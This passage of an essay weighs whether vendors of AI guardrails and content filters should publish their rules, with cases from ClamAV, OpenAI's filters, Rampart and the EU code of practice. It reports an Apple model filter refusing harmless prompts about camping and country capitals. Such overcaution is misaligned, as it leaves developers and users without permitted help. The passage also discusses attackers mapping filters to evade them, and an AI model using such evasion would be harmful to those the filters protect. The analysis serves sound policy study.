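The calculation so far assumes that auditors learn nothing unless the vendor publishes. Suppose instead that they would carry out a share a of the same work by extracting the rules themselves. The benefit of publication falls to 1,000 × (1 − a). If a equals q, the net benefit becomes

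1,000 × (1 − q) × (1 − d),

and q no longer affects whether publication is a good idea, only how much depends on it. This resembles the cancellation in Anderson's theorem.

A high q is therefore a reason to publish the rules only if attackers find extraction easier or more acceptable than auditors do. In the United States they probably do, because section 1201 deters cautious researchers more than scammers. If so, locks on rule sets hinder the people who would report errors more than they hinder attackers.

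Real vendors don't know q or d, and harm from evasion is hard to compare with harm from wrongful blocking. The example can still help a vendor decide whether to publish a particular rule. A list of slurs has a low d because the words are already well known. A secret exception that switches off half of a product's rules has a very high d, and the vendor should remove the exception before publishing anything.

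### Rules published on purpose

Some developers publish their rules even though attackers will read them. ClamAV has offered its malware signatures openly for more than 20 years. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, publishes its rules and the points each one adds to a message's score, so a spammer can check a message before sending it. But the filter can also learn from the mail each organisation receives, and a spammer can't easily see what it has learned.

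Both projects were open from the start, so neither can be compared with an earlier period of secrecy. Wressnegger and colleagues found that it was about as easy to forge matches for ClamAV's public signatures as for one commercial scanner's secret ones. This is only a rough comparison, because the test didn't measure missed malware and the scanners differed in more than secrecy.

OpenAI's public guardrail model, gpt-oss-safeguard, judges content against a written policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, it is based on an internal tool that lets OpenAI change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, although this kind of reasoning takes more computing power and time. An organisation can use the model with its own policy and keep that policy on a server. If it puts both the model and the policy on a phone, the phone's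 owner has everything needed to test the rules.

In 2026 OpenAI also released Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text and masks it. It can run on the user's own computer, without sending the text to a server. OpenAI published the weights and the eight categories it looks for, which include names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. On a standard test it found 98% of the personal information, and 94% of what it masked was personal. The company wants such tools to be "easier to inspect, run, adapt, and improve". But it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work, so studying the public one doesn't show exactly how the internal one behaves.

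The US government's National Design Studio released a similar filter called Rampart in June. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a 14.7-megabyte program that runs in a web browser and removes personal information before a message leaves the device. It uses written patterns to catch information with a fixed format, such as social security numbers, and a small language model to catch names and street addresses. The code and the model are public.

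Rampart found 98.4% of private terms in a test covering seven languages, compared with 97.4% for Privacy Filter and 63.8% for a cloud service from Amazon. The test data came from the same collection as much of Rampart's training data, which probably raised its score. The figures also don't count how much harmless text each filter removed, so a filter that masked every word would score 100%.

Privacy Filter and Rampart are good candidates for publication because they mostly protect the person who uses them. Someone who doesn't want to send their address to a chatbot has no reason to evade the filter, so d in the invented example would be close to zero. Publication is also especially useful here because it lets people check that the filter really works on the device. But an employer who used the same software to stop staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot would have to expect some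 staff to look for gaps.

Neither announcement includes data on whether publication led to more evasion. OpenAI's documentation includes adversarial tests, but these measure how well the filter handles difficult text, not whether attackers do better when they have the weights. No direct measurement of this effect appears to exist for any of the published rules described here. Anderson suggested comparing programs that had split into an open and a closed version. A vendor could run a more controlled test by publishing a randomly chosen half of its rules and counting how often people got past each half.

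### What secrecy costs app developers

The harm from secrecy is easier to observe than the effect of publication. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, developers describe trying to build products around an Apple filter that gave them only a vague error. One was making a camping assistant, a sensible use for a model that works offline. The filter rejected more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent.

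Another developer asked a test version for the capital of France and got a guardrail error. Questions about other real countries failed as well, but the model answered questions about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that country names had triggered a rule about politics. The questions worked in the next test version, so Apple had changed something, but the developer still didn't know whether the guess was right.

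A third developer's app imports users' personal writing. During testing, the filter rejected a journal entry about a violent crime against a friend. The developer wasn't sure whether to stop using Apple's model for such material, and asked for an error message that identified the content that caused the rejection.

An Apple employee apologised, said the company was working to reduce false alarms, and asked developers to send in prompts that the guardrails had wrongly rejected. This is a form of outside auditing, but developers can report only the cases they run into, and they may be unable to send the most useful examples because those contain their users' private text. According to a later post, identical, harmless requests to analyse songs failed only some of the time, which makes it even harder to work out a rule by testing.

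These complaints don't show that Apple should publish its whole rule set. The camping developer couldn't have learned from a table of classifier weights why the filter flagged a tent. The category of harm and the score behind the decision would have been more useful, though they would also help someone mapping the rules.

### Publishing part of a rule set

A vendor can take a middle course between secrecy and full publication by describing the categories a rule covers without listing its entries. Microsoft, for example, names the four kinds of harm that its classifier covers. This tells developers that the filter looks for violence, but gives attackers little that they couldn't have guessed. Categories alone can mislead, however. The safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, didn't cover violence, though outsiders might reasonably have expected it to. To be useful, a description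 therefore also has to cover what the filter leaves out and how often it is wrong.

In November 2026 OpenAI published much of this for a new classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers the architecture, training data, definitions, performance across demographic groups, tests with outside partners, known limitations, and additional internal signals for the most severe kinds of material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms had relied on a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unknown images, and that the classifiers' makers had been reluctant to publish evidence of how well they worked.

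Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse. A flagged image would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to show abuse, or "about twice as likely" in OpenAI's words. At one partner company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. A platform can use these figures to plan how many human reviewers it needs, but they are very little help to someone trying to disguise an image.

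OpenAI keeps the model on its servers and offers it through an online interface to organisations that it has approved. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an applicant must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Vetting should also keep out people who would test altered images until one passed. But independent researchers who don't run a platform may have no way to check OpenAI's figures.

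Organisations that hold lists of known abuse images share them on similar terms. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to the American center for its lists and to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, for a matching service open to eligible small businesses. Swire calls this the information-sharing case, in which disclosure helps both sides a great deal and the owner tries to reach only the defenders. He warned that limiting disclosure this way becomes difficult when thousands or millions of people need the information, because somebody will leak it. Vetted access therefore suits a classifier on a server better than one on a phone, since a vendor can't vet everyone who buys a phone.

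A vendor can also publish rules after they have expired. Valve did so in 2014 when it explained an anti-cheat check that no longer worked. Delayed release suits rules about short-lived threats, such as a particular scam script, because outsiders can judge whether the rule was reasonable and attackers gain little. It works less well for word lists, which change slowly. A fixed publication date would also pressure the vendor to correct embarrassing mistakes beforehand. Anderson makes a similar point about software flaws, which vendors may do little to fix without the threat of eventual disclosure.

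Finally, a vendor can give the details to a regulator and a summary to the public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes this approach. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and its safety measures. They publish a summary when one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive business information.

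Most guardrails on phones probably fall outside that chapter. EU law presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 3 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²³, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. The chapter also mainly covers dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, rather than filters wrongly blocking news articles. A company that used the same filter with a much larger model on its servers might have to describe the filter in that model's report, but could still leave the word list out of the public summary.
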